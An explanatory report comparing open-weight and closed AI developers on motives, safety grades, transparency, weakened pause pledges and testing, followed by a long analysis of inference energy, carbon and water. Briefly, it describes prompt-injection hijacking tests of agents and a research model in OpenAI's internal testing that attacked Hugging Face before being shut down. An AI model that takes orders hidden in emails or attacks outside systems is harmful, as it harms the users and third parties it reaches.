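| Z.ai | Hosted access and subscriptions | Publishes its best models |
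| OpenAI | Subscriptions and API access | Signed the July 2026 open letter, but keeps its best models closed |
| Anthropic | Subscriptions and API access | Declined to sign, and wants compulsory tests for all strong models |

Nvidia sells chips to both kinds of developer, so it profits when more people run models, whoever made them. PPC Land reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter with the comment that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", a position that suits Nvidia's business. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it can give away a model that OpenAI would have to charge for. It has opened some models and kept others closed, which suggests that it decides case by case what suits it.

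Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, having doubled every year since 2022. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July CAISI put its value at $65 billion, about 620 times its 2025 revenue. Convincing people that GLM will become important therefore matters far more to Z.ai than this year's sales. Free weights are good publicity for GLM and also advertise the paid service. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that the low price of Z.ai's API gives developers another reason to choose GLM-5.2, besides its open licence.

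OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Weeks after the letter appeared, its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company can consistently support open weights in general and oppose publishing the most dangerous ones. But this position would also do the least damage to OpenAI's products, because it permits weaker competitors and restricts the strongest.

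Anthropic has attracted the most suspicion, from David Sacks and others. PPC Land cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. The source named no company, and Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban.

Compulsory testing could still help Anthropic, because a large company can spread the cost over more customers. But its proposals exempt small developers. A transparency scheme it proposed in 2025 would have applied only to frontier developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was just over $100 million, so it would have met the threshold if America had applied it to foreign companies.

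These commercial motives don't refute anyone's argument. Nobody can withdraw published weights, and that would be true even if Anthropic said it only to sell more subscriptions. People can test Huang's claim that open models strengthen cybersecurity, and its truth doesn't depend on how many chips he sells.

Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as which tests it ran and left unpublished. They also make a company's statements and actions more telling when these cost it money. Amodei, for instance, criticised a ban on Chinese models even though the ban would have helped Anthropic. Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to drop its two limits on military use. Z.ai's warning that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking is weaker evidence of candour, because it also advertised the model.

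### Do closed developers get better safety grades?

For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators range from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

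| Company | Country | Best model's weights in June 2026 | Answered the institute's survey | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Closed | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | Closed | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | Closed | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | Closed | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | Open | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Closed | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | Closed | No | 0.65 |
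| DeepSeek | China | Open | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Open | No | 0.33 |

The six closed developers score 1.63 on average, and the three open-weight developers score 0.56. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of this difference. Without them, the closed average falls to 0.95. One closed developer, xAI, scores below Z.ai, which is open-weight.

It is almost impossible to separate the effect of closed weights from that of nationality. No American company in the index had published the weights of its best model, so there is no American open-weight developer to compare with OpenAI. China is the only country with both kinds of developer. Of its two open-weight companies, Z.ai is practically tied with Alibaba, which kept its best model private, and DeepSeek is behind them. Three companies are far too few to settle the question, but they give no sign that keeping its best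 model private made Alibaba more careful.

Money doesn't explain the ranking well either. Alibaba is much larger than Z.ai but did no better, and Google and Meta both scored below Anthropic, a much younger company. Wealth probably helps a developer that already wants to test its models, since outside experts and long evaluations are expensive. But xAI's result shows that a well-funded company can still neglect this work.

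All five companies that answered the survey rank above all four that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's grade by giving the experts more to credit. The institute admits it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It also couldn't check the companies' claims independently or assess how well they protect their weights from theft.

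The definitions of a few indicators favor or penalize openness. The one on fine-tuning counts published weights against a company unless something stops users from removing the safeguards. This is reasonable for judging misuse, but it puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage from the start. The privacy indicator favors them, because it gives credit if people can run the company's best model privately. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which reflects the company's policy views as much as its conduct.

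The standard safety tests in the index don't consistently favour closed models, and a company's rank depends heavily on which refusals are counted. On Stanford's AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses 5,694 requests that break common rules, the open-weight GLM-5.1 came first with 0.94. GPT-5.5 scored 0.93, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.86 and Mistral's model scored only 0.40. On a set of hazardous virology questions, where a lower score is better, GLM-5.1 scored 98.4, far worse than Opus 4.7's 42.3, but Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5.

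SaferAI, which tested GLM-5.2's refusals, also rates companies' written plans for managing risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic the highest score, 35%, and Meta 22%, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). The Future of Life Institute also put Anthropic first in 2025 and 2026. Its own experts assign the grades, but its section on safety plans uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, so the two organizations' results aren't fully independent.

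Plans are also more common among open-weight developers than the nine-company table suggests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including Nvidia, Amazon and Meta, which all release weights. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese company is on the list. This again suggests that a developer's home country, and the pressure it faces there, may matter as much as its decision to publish weights.

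### Who discloses more?

Open-weight developers disclose more than closed developers do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they tell the public, such as where the training data came from and how people use the model. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every broad area.

Some of the open-weight developers' lead is automatic, because anyone who downloads a model can see its size and architecture, while OpenAI and Google earned no points for describing theirs. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, also pulls the open-weight average up. It scored 95, when the average for all 13 companies was 41. DeepSeek scored 32, and people who inspect its weights in detail can still know very little about what went into them. Alibaba scored 26, and Meta was also in the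 bottom half.

On questions about how they built their models, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine. This supports the argument that some customers can make a developer more careful. A bank's lawyers will ask where the training data came from before signing a contract, but someone who wants help writing a poem probably won't. With only four such companies, though, IBM's unusual score could account for much of the gap.

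Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes differences in transparency between companies mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not to incentives across the industry. The scores can't really separate the two, since a company that sells to banks may choose transparency because banks demand it.

The average fell by 17 points in a year. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Part of the decline is due to the researchers making several questions harder, but companies had also become less cooperative. Of those the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

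The index's results are old by now. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the team examined models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and had to compile the reports for six companies itself, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that one of the researchers joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finished scoring, and that a colleague reviewed his work. A more basic limit is that the index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by honestly publishing the results of weak safety tests.

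### Promises that depend on competitors

The leading closed developers once promised to stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped those promises. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

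Judging by the invented example, they would find this kind of safeguard the hardest to keep. A company that pauses alone loses customers immediately, and the public gains little if a rival then releases an equally dangerous model. The new wording would be easier to defend as a promise the company might keep if its conditions were clear. Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse the option of a joint slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies don't define what would trigger one, what would end it, or who would decide. Without those terms, any company could justify continuing by pointing to a competitor that hadn't stopped.

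Open-weight developers have mostly avoided weakening their safety pledges by making fewer of them. At the time of the index, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework. They have broken fewer promises than Anthropic, but that is little reason to trust them more.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026 and began looking for defence work. Anthropic kept the two limits over which it lost the Pentagon contract. Even so, the index's reviewers criticised its military work, citing reports that Claude may have helped to select a school in Iran that the US military bombed. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system.

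The closed developers' own employees put some pressure on them to be more careful. Axios reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Anthropic joined it as a company. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, which is some help to employees who want to report a danger. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't always live up to their policies, and gave Meta's enforcement of an agreement not to criticise the company as the clearest example.

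Outside testing is better at the top closed companies than anywhere else in the index, but it has large gaps. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, who might hesitate to upset a client. OpenAI also disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. The attack on Hugging Face that July, which came out of OpenAI's internal testing, shows that a model can cause harm before release. OpenAI then shut down the research model responsible, though it had not been willing to promise a pause in advance.

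### What open-weight developers test

Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or refusals, so CAISI ran its own tests. The model refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, such as planning sabotage. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated malicious purpose. SaferAI, which got no refusals, may have tested requests closer to the second kind.

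GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked on it. It also resisted attacks designed for it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. This is what we would expect from commercial incentives. A company that pays Z.ai for an office assistant has a strong reason to care whether a stranger's email can take it over, but much less reason to care whether the same model helps someone else write an exploit. However, a single model isn't much evidence for a general rule.

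The Next Web reported that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer a journalist's questions about it. Z.ai disclosed more for GLM-5.3, including the model's scores on two hacking tests. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI also fills at least part of the gap that the index's reviewers complained about.

DeepSeek's record is worse, even where it had paying users to protect. In 2025 security researchers found that anyone on the internet could open one of its databases, which held more than a million records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek closed the database within about half an hour of the researchers' first message but never replied. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss remain the best example of what an open-weight developer can do before release, but OpenAI earns its money from closed models and could easily afford the tests.

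Law can make up for a weak commercial motive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents with giving Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. In 2026 the reviewers were less impressed, and thought Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades largely reflected those rules rather than the companies' own initiative. A required safeguard can protect the public just as well as a voluntary one, but a company that adopts it only because it has to is unlikely to do more than the rules require.

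American policy adds to the imbalance between the two kinds of developer. The White House's voluntary scheme reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones. An Illinois law requires independent audits. In the invented example, a $60 million fine for skipping the extra safety work would make a month's delay worthwhile for both developers. An American regulator could collect that fine from OpenAI or Meta, but probably not from Z.ai.

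## Does a reply from a mainstream model use more energy than one from an open-weight model?

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how much electricity it takes to run the model. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights, for example, didn't change the energy used by a reply from the company's own servers. That energy depends mainly on the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of people sharing the chips. Mainstream models have an advantage in sharing because they have so many users, but a host can also serve an open-weight model to many people at once.

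### Power, speed and length

A simple formula gives the energy:

energy per reply = (power drawn ÷ tokens per second × tokens in the reply) + cooling + idle time

Dividing watts by tokens per second gives joules per token, and 3,600 joules make one watt-hour (Wh). A 100-watt television uses 1 Wh in 36 seconds. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) use almost the same formula. To account for cooling and power conversion, they multiply the result by a factor that they mostly put between 1.05 and 1.40.

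Here are three invented cases for a reply of 500 tokens, or a few paragraphs, before adding cooling and idle time:

| Set-up | Power | Tokens per second | Energy per token | Energy per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server shared by many users | 10 kW | 10,000 | 1 joule | 0.14 Wh |
| The same server with one user | 10 kW | 50 | 200 joules | 28 Wh |
| Small model on a laptop | 40 W | 20 | 2 joules | 0.28 Wh |

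All three machines could be running open-weight models. The laptop uses twice as much energy as the server does when it is shared, but only a hundredth of what the server uses when it serves only one person. The laptop's small model would probably give worse answers, which the formula doesn't account for.

Sharing a chip saves energy because a chip serving one person has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token. With batching, the chip can use each fetch to calculate the next token for many conversations at once.

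The 200-fold gap in the table is too large to be typical, because a real server draws less power when it has only one user. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested seven set-ups on a server with eight GPUs (the chips that run the model). When the server handled one request at a time instead of a full load, it produced tokens 11 times more slowly, but its power draw fell only by a factor of 1.5. Each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average, and 18.5 times as much in the worst case.

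Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, found a larger gap on a two-GPU server running the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. The server used 29.8 joules per token when solving maths problems one at a time, but 0.92 when 16 chat requests arrived every second. At those rates, a 500-token reply would use 4.1 Wh in the first case and 0.13 Wh in the second. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since one was maths and the other was chat.

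Idle time can be worse still for a small organisation. Suppose a clinic leaves its server on all day and it draws 1 kW even when nobody is using it. That uses 24 kWh a day, which is 120 Wh per reply if staff ask for 200 replies, but only 1.2 Wh if they ask for 20,000.

### Why some models use much more

A larger model usually needs more energy per token, but many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that an ordinary query on a busy server uses 0.39 Wh with Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its weights, and 0.09 Wh with the 70-billion-weight version. Mixtral 8x22B needs about 0.06 Wh even though it has more weights than the smaller Llama, because it uses only some of them for each token.

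The length of the text often matters more than the size of the model. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and users may see only a summary of it or nothing at all. The hidden tokens still use energy. In Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, the energy for a request with I input tokens and O output tokens comes to roughly:

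energy = a × I + b × O + c × O × (I + O/2)

The values of a, b and c depend on the model's design and the hardware. The first term is the energy used to read the prompt, and the second is the basic energy used to produce each token. The third arises because the model has to process all the earlier text for every new token. On average, half the reply already exists when a token is produced, hence O/2. Because of the third term, doubling the length of a long reply more than doubles its energy use.

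The formula predicts that a small Qwen model working on competition maths uses 25 times as much energy for 5.8 times as many tokens. The model's accuracy rose from 3% to 46% over the same range, so the extra energy may be justified if the answer has to be right.

Luo and colleagues found almost no increase in energy per token when they turned reasoning on. This may be because they served one request at a time, so loading the model's weights probably used more energy than processing the earlier text. Yang and Armour found that on fully loaded servers, tokens late in a long reply took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as early ones. The stored text of long conversations fills the memory, so fewer users can share the chips.

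Hardware makes a smaller difference. Yang and Armour ran the same models on four machines and found that the least efficient, a pair of older workstation cards, used about twice as much energy as a newer one. Which models were most and least efficient barely changed from machine to machine. Storing the weights in FP8, a less precise 8-bit format, saved about a quarter of the energy with almost no loss in test scores.

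Because of these differences, energy use varies hugely even among open-weight models. IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning on used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma-4-26B with reasoning off, and scored slightly lower. For somebody switching from Claude to an open-weight model to save energy, the most important decision is therefore which open-weight model to use.

### What the published figures measure

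Published energy figures for a single open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, differ more than fortyfold. Oviedo and colleagues list an average of 1.72 Wh per query from the AI Energy Score and a median of 0.04 Wh from ML.ENERGY, both with 16 bits per weight.

Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) presents the AI Energy Score as a standard way to compare models. The score is based on tests that run one request at a time, whereas ML.ENERGY simulates a busy commercial service. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), which builds on ML.ENERGY, argues that testing one request at a time inflates the energy figures and makes them unrepresentative. That criticism is fair for ChatGPT, but a person running a model alone at home is closer to the AI Energy Score's conditions. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) treats the two as designed for different purposes.

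Google has published the most detailed figure for a closed model. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh, based on measurements of Google's own servers in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the rest of the server 0.06, and idle machines and cooling about 0.02 each. The figure leaves out training, the user's device and the internet connection. The researchers got 0.10 Wh when they counted only the chips in the most efficient data centres.

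The median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Long requests to a less efficient model can therefore use a lot of electricity without changing the median, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably underestimate the total.

In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh. He didn't explain what the figure included or how the company had calculated it.

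Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, published in July 2025, gives 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token reply from its assistant, Le Chat. Google reports 0.03 grams and 0.26 millilitres. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Mistral's reply produces 38 times the emissions and uses 173 times as much water.

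Most of that comparison is meaningless because the two companies measure different things. Google credits itself for the clean electricity it buys. Without that credit, its figures imply about 0.09 grams per prompt, which cuts the gap to twelvefold. Google also counts only the water that cools its data centres, while Mistral's life-cycle study includes hardware manufacture, according to Carbone 4, a consultancy that worked on it. Google doesn't disclose how long its median reply is, and Mistral doesn't disclose how much energy its reply takes, so nobody outside the companies can compare the two on the same basis.

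Outsiders have also tried to estimate the energy use of closed models from the speed of their replies. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, did this for 30 models, combining the speeds with assumptions about hardware and data centres. The highest estimates were for OpenAI's closed o3 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, both at more than 33 Wh for a long prompt. The estimate for the closed GPT-4.1 nano was less than a seventieth of that. Outsiders can't see how many requests a provider processes together. If it processes twice as many as the researchers assumed, the true figure could be about half their estimate.

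| Figure | Who produced it | Method | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 0.24 Wh | Google | Measured on its own servers | Servers, idle machines and cooling |
| ChatGPT, 0.34 Wh | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Le Chat, 1.14 g of carbon | Mistral | Life-cycle study | No separate energy figure |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 0.04 Wh | ML.ENERGY | Measured, with many requests at once | GPUs only |
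| Llama 3.1 70B, 1.72 Wh | AI Energy Score | Measured, with one request at a time | GPUs only |
| o3 and DeepSeek-R1, over 33 Wh | Jegham and colleagues | Estimated from reply speed | Servers and cooling, for long prompts |

The GPU-only figures leave out the electricity used by other parts such as processors and fans, which was 41–45% of the total on the server that Luo and colleagues tested.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published energy estimates and adjusted them as far as possible to count the same things. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer still ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh. But five of them, which describe the standard ChatGPT or Gemini model or a typical large commercial service, fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues calculated one of those five, 0.31 Wh, from three large open-weight models, assuming a busy data centre.

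This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, and it suggests that large open-weight models and closed ones use similar amounts of energy for ordinary chat when both run on busy servers. It is far from conclusive. Oviedo and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI computing, and they assumed efficient batching. Elsworth and colleagues think earlier benchmarks gave higher figures than Google's partly because the open models tested were probably less efficient. Gemini may be more efficient than those models, but Google didn't test it side by side with open models.

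All these models are also old. Among the companies Bahi looked at, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral had published figures per query, and Mistral's were for carbon and water. Yang and Armour couldn't measure closed models directly and had no machine big enough to run open-weight models with more than 400 billion weights. Comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore be mostly guesswork.

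### Reasoning and agents

In Bahi's database, a short chat answer uses about 0.34 Wh, a reasoning answer 4.7 Wh, and one coding agent task 150 Wh, about 440 times as much as the short answer. The last two figures are rough, because nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from Jegham and colleagues and the agent figure comes from one person's records.

Direct measurements show that reasoning increases energy use, but the size of the increase varies. A December 2025 study by the AI Energy Score project found that reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average to answer 1,000 prompts as models not using reasoning, according to Fortune (2025). Yang and Armour found an increase of about 3.7 times from turning reasoning on in the same open-weight models. Their test questions were hard enough to produce fairly long answers even without reasoning, which may explain the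 smaller increase. With reasoning on, scores rose by a median of 4.5 points but fell in eight of 44 comparisons, partly because the models reached the length limit before finishing.

The newest version of ML.ENERGY, announced in The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026), includes reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-R1 used a median of 7.45 Wh per answer on these tasks, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. This is only about 0.33 Wh per 500 tokens, so most of the energy use came from the length of the answers.

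Agents use even more energy because they call the model repeatedly, and each call includes most of what happened before. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite records from GitHub's coding agent in which the median request contained 68,000 tokens, compared with roughly 1,000 in a chat. Providers save work by caching the results of processing earlier text, but the model still has to look back over that text for every token it writes. For a small Llama model, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that a 68,000-token request takes 13 times as much energy as a 5,000-token one, or 4.8 times with caching.

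Nobody outside the companies knows how much energy models use to re-read cached text. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Of nearly a billion tokens, 95% were cached text that the model was reading again. The estimated energy use was about 10 kWh with a method that ignores cached text and about 250 kWh with one that includes it, an average of 13 or 330 Wh for each of the 752 tasks. Neither method has been checked against an electricity meter for such long requests.

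The 150 Wh figure has the same weakness. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calculated it from his own agent logs and published it in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, which argues that the reassuring numbers for chat no longer describe how people use AI. Fast Company Middle East misprinted the figure as 150 kilowatt-hours, a thousand times too much. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, also derived an amount per token from published figures for ordinary queries and multiplied it by the tokens in real Claude Code sessions.

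Luo and colleagues measured energy use with a meter, but for an open-weight model. Their agent used an average of about 830 Wh per programming task over 50 tasks. This is much higher than the estimates for Claude Code, but the tasks were different and the agent had a whole server to itself. The server kept drawing power while the agent ran tests and the GPUs were nearly idle. A busy host could have used those GPUs to serve other users during that time.

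### Carbon and water

The same reply can cause very different emissions depending on where the electricity comes from. The table converts Bahi's figures to emissions using the American average of 384 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh, and an assumed 50 grams for a grid that runs mostly on nuclear and hydroelectric power. For water, it uses Google's average of 1.15 litres per kWh.

| Task | Energy | Carbon, US average | Carbon, low-carbon grid | Cooling water |
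|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.13 g | 0.02 g | 0.4 mL |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.8 g | 0.24 g | 5 mL |
| Agent task | 150 Wh | 58 g | 7.5 g | 170 mL |

Carbon emissions differ nearly eightfold between the grids, a bigger difference than many people could make by switching between two large models. The grid doesn't directly affect cooling water, which depends on the data centre's design and the local climate. The table leaves out the water that power stations use. If they evaporated 1 litre per kWh on one grid and 3 on another, the agent task would need another 150 or 450 millilitres. A lower-carbon grid doesn't always use less water, because hydroelectric reservoirs and nuclear plants can evaporate a lot.

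A small model running on a laptop uses local electricity, so in a coal-burning region it could cause more emissions than a larger model running in a region with cleaner power. Customers of a closed service usually can't choose where it processes their requests, but people using an open-weight model can look for a host in a country with clean electricity.

### Why a cheap reply may use more energy

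Providers publish their prices, which can serve as a rough guide to energy use. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) assumes that API prices typically reflect the cost of computing, and uses them to divide a request's energy between input and output. A provider that needs more chips for each reply has to pay for both the chips and their power, so one company's large model will probably cost more and use more energy than its small one.

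But electricity is a tiny part of the price. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol both cost $10 per million output tokens in October, so a 500-token reply cost half a cent. If that reply used 0.34 Wh, the electricity would have cost about 0.007 cents at $0.20 per kWh, or 1.4% of the price. One model could use five times as much energy as the other and still sell for the same price.

Hardware costs much more than electricity. Yang and Armour compared four machines, each with enough chips to produce the same amount of text. The chips would cost roughly $24,000–34,000 second-hand, and their electricity $500–1,700 a year. A provider that has already paid for its old chips could therefore undercut a competitor whose new chips use half the power.

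A low price per token can also mislead if the model writes far more tokens. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite a case in which the model with the lower listed price cost up to 28 times as much in total. Token count is a better guide to energy than price, but ranking models by it still put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order in Yang and Armour's tests. A monthly subscription fee doesn't reflect the energy each reply uses, since an agent task that stays within the plan's limits costs the user no more than a one-line answer.

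### How to use less

Someone who asks twenty short questions a day uses about 7 Wh, roughly enough to boil a quarter of a cup of water. Switching between Claude and a hosted GLM would save very little energy, even if one used half as much as the other.

Heavy users can save much more, mainly by using agents selectively. In Bahi's example, a day with twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one agent task uses 176 Wh, and the agent task accounts for 85% of that. Starting each task in a new session also saves energy, because the agent doesn't have to reread unrelated work. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that this would have cut the engineer's energy use by about 60%. However, users have to explain the background again when a new task depends on an old one.

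The next best step is to turn off reasoning for easy questions. In each size class that Yang and Armour tested, at least one model with reasoning off came within five points of the best score and used a quarter to a sixth of the energy. A smaller model is often good enough for summarising an email, whether it is a cheap closed model or an open-weight one running on a laptop the user already owns.

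An organisation that runs its own model should first keep the machine busy. Ten departments sharing one server will usually use less energy than ten departments with a server each. A clinic with 200 requests a day would do better with a hosting provider unless it needs to keep its data in-house. Any organisation that does self-host should choose a model that fits in the chips' own memory. Yang and Armour found that running larger models by keeping some of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory took 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token.

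## Are the environmental claims against large AI developers borne out?

One person's chatbot use takes little electricity, but critics of large AI developers mostly object to the industry's total demand and to where it builds data centres. They say the data centres strain the grid, raise other people's bills, add fossil-fuel generation, drain local water and pollute the air nearby. They also accuse the companies of hiding the figures.

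### Strain on the grid

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used totals for data-centre electricity use. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025. The agency projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

These totals include email, shopping and video as well as AI. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. Total use rose by about 70 TWh. If use by ordinary data centres didn't fall, AI-focused ones added at most that amount, and since this was 50% growth, they used at most about 210 TWh in 2025, or 44% of the total. Some AI also runs in ordinary data centres, so this limit doesn't cover all AI.

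The outlook for data centre electricity use has hardly changed since April 2025, when the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 TWh for 2030. Investment has boomed, but shortages of grid equipment and memory chips are slowing construction.

Data centres still account for a modest part of the worldwide rise in electricity demand. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes nearly 45% of the 2025 increase to buildings, a category that includes data centres, appliances, air conditioners and heat pumps. The strain is much greater where data centres cluster. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that data centres already use 4–5% of American electricity, and that the Electric Power Research Institute projects 9–17% by 2030.

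### Who pays for new power plants?

A large new customer can lower everyone's bills if the local grid has spare capacity, because it helps pay for existing plants. If the utility has to build new plants, bills may rise. The IEA says the result depends on local supply and on how regulators divide the costs.

In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building roughly $20 billion of power infrastructure for a Meta data centre. Entergy had assured customers that Meta would cover the costs, but at a hearing on 7 October 2026 an executive conceded that ordinary customers could have to pay part of them if Meta left early, or even if it stayed for its full 20-year agreement, because some plants would not be paid off by then. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) also reports that Entergy still expects the project to save other customers $4 billion over two decades, but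 does not guarantee these savings.

If the utility spread the $20 billion evenly over 30 years, a third of it, $6.7 billion, would remain unpaid when Meta's agreement ended. That is more than the promised savings. Customers would have working power plants for that money and might need them by then, but they, rather than Meta, would bear the risk of not needing them.

AI can therefore raise electricity bills, as critics say, but it does not always do so. A contract that makes the developer pay for the power plants over their whole life would remove most of this risk.

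### Fossil power and clean-power certificates

Big technology companies usually reply to complaints about fossil fuels by citing the clean electricity they buy. Whether this is an adequate answer depends on which of two emissions figures one uses.

A data centre that uses 1 TWh a year on a grid emitting 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour has annual "location-based" emissions of 400,000 tonnes. If the company buys certificates for 1 TWh from a wind farm elsewhere, it can report "market-based" emissions of zero, even though the power stations near the data centre emit as much as before. The purchase cuts emissions elsewhere if the company's money got the wind farm built, but if the farm would have run anyway, only the reported figure changes.

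The two figures can be very far apart. For the electricity it bought in 2022, Meta reported emissions of 273 tonnes on the market basis and more than 3.8 million tonnes on the location basis.

According to Google's 2025 environmental report, the company's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, while the reported emissions from their energy fell by 12% after counting clean-power purchases. Microsoft's 2025 report put its total emissions 23% above their 2020 level. Much of that came from suppliers, including makers of steel, concrete and chips, and electricity certificates can't cancel those emissions. Amazon's emissions rose 6% in 2024, but they include its delivery business, so the increase is weak evidence about AI. None of these reports separated AI from the company's other computing.

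Some American developers are building gas plants on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA estimates that such plants could supply 15–27 gigawatts by 2030. It also found that to stay reliable they need 30–70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. Only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building, so many may never open.

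The claim that AI adds fossil-fuel generation is correct, though the global amount is easy to exaggerate. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

### Water

At Google's average of 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data centre running constantly would use about 2.8 million litres a day, roughly as much as 9,000 Americans use at home. That would be a noticeable draw on a small town's supply in a dry region, though it might hardly affect a city on a large river. Cooling systems that recirculate water or rely on air use much less water, but often more electricity.

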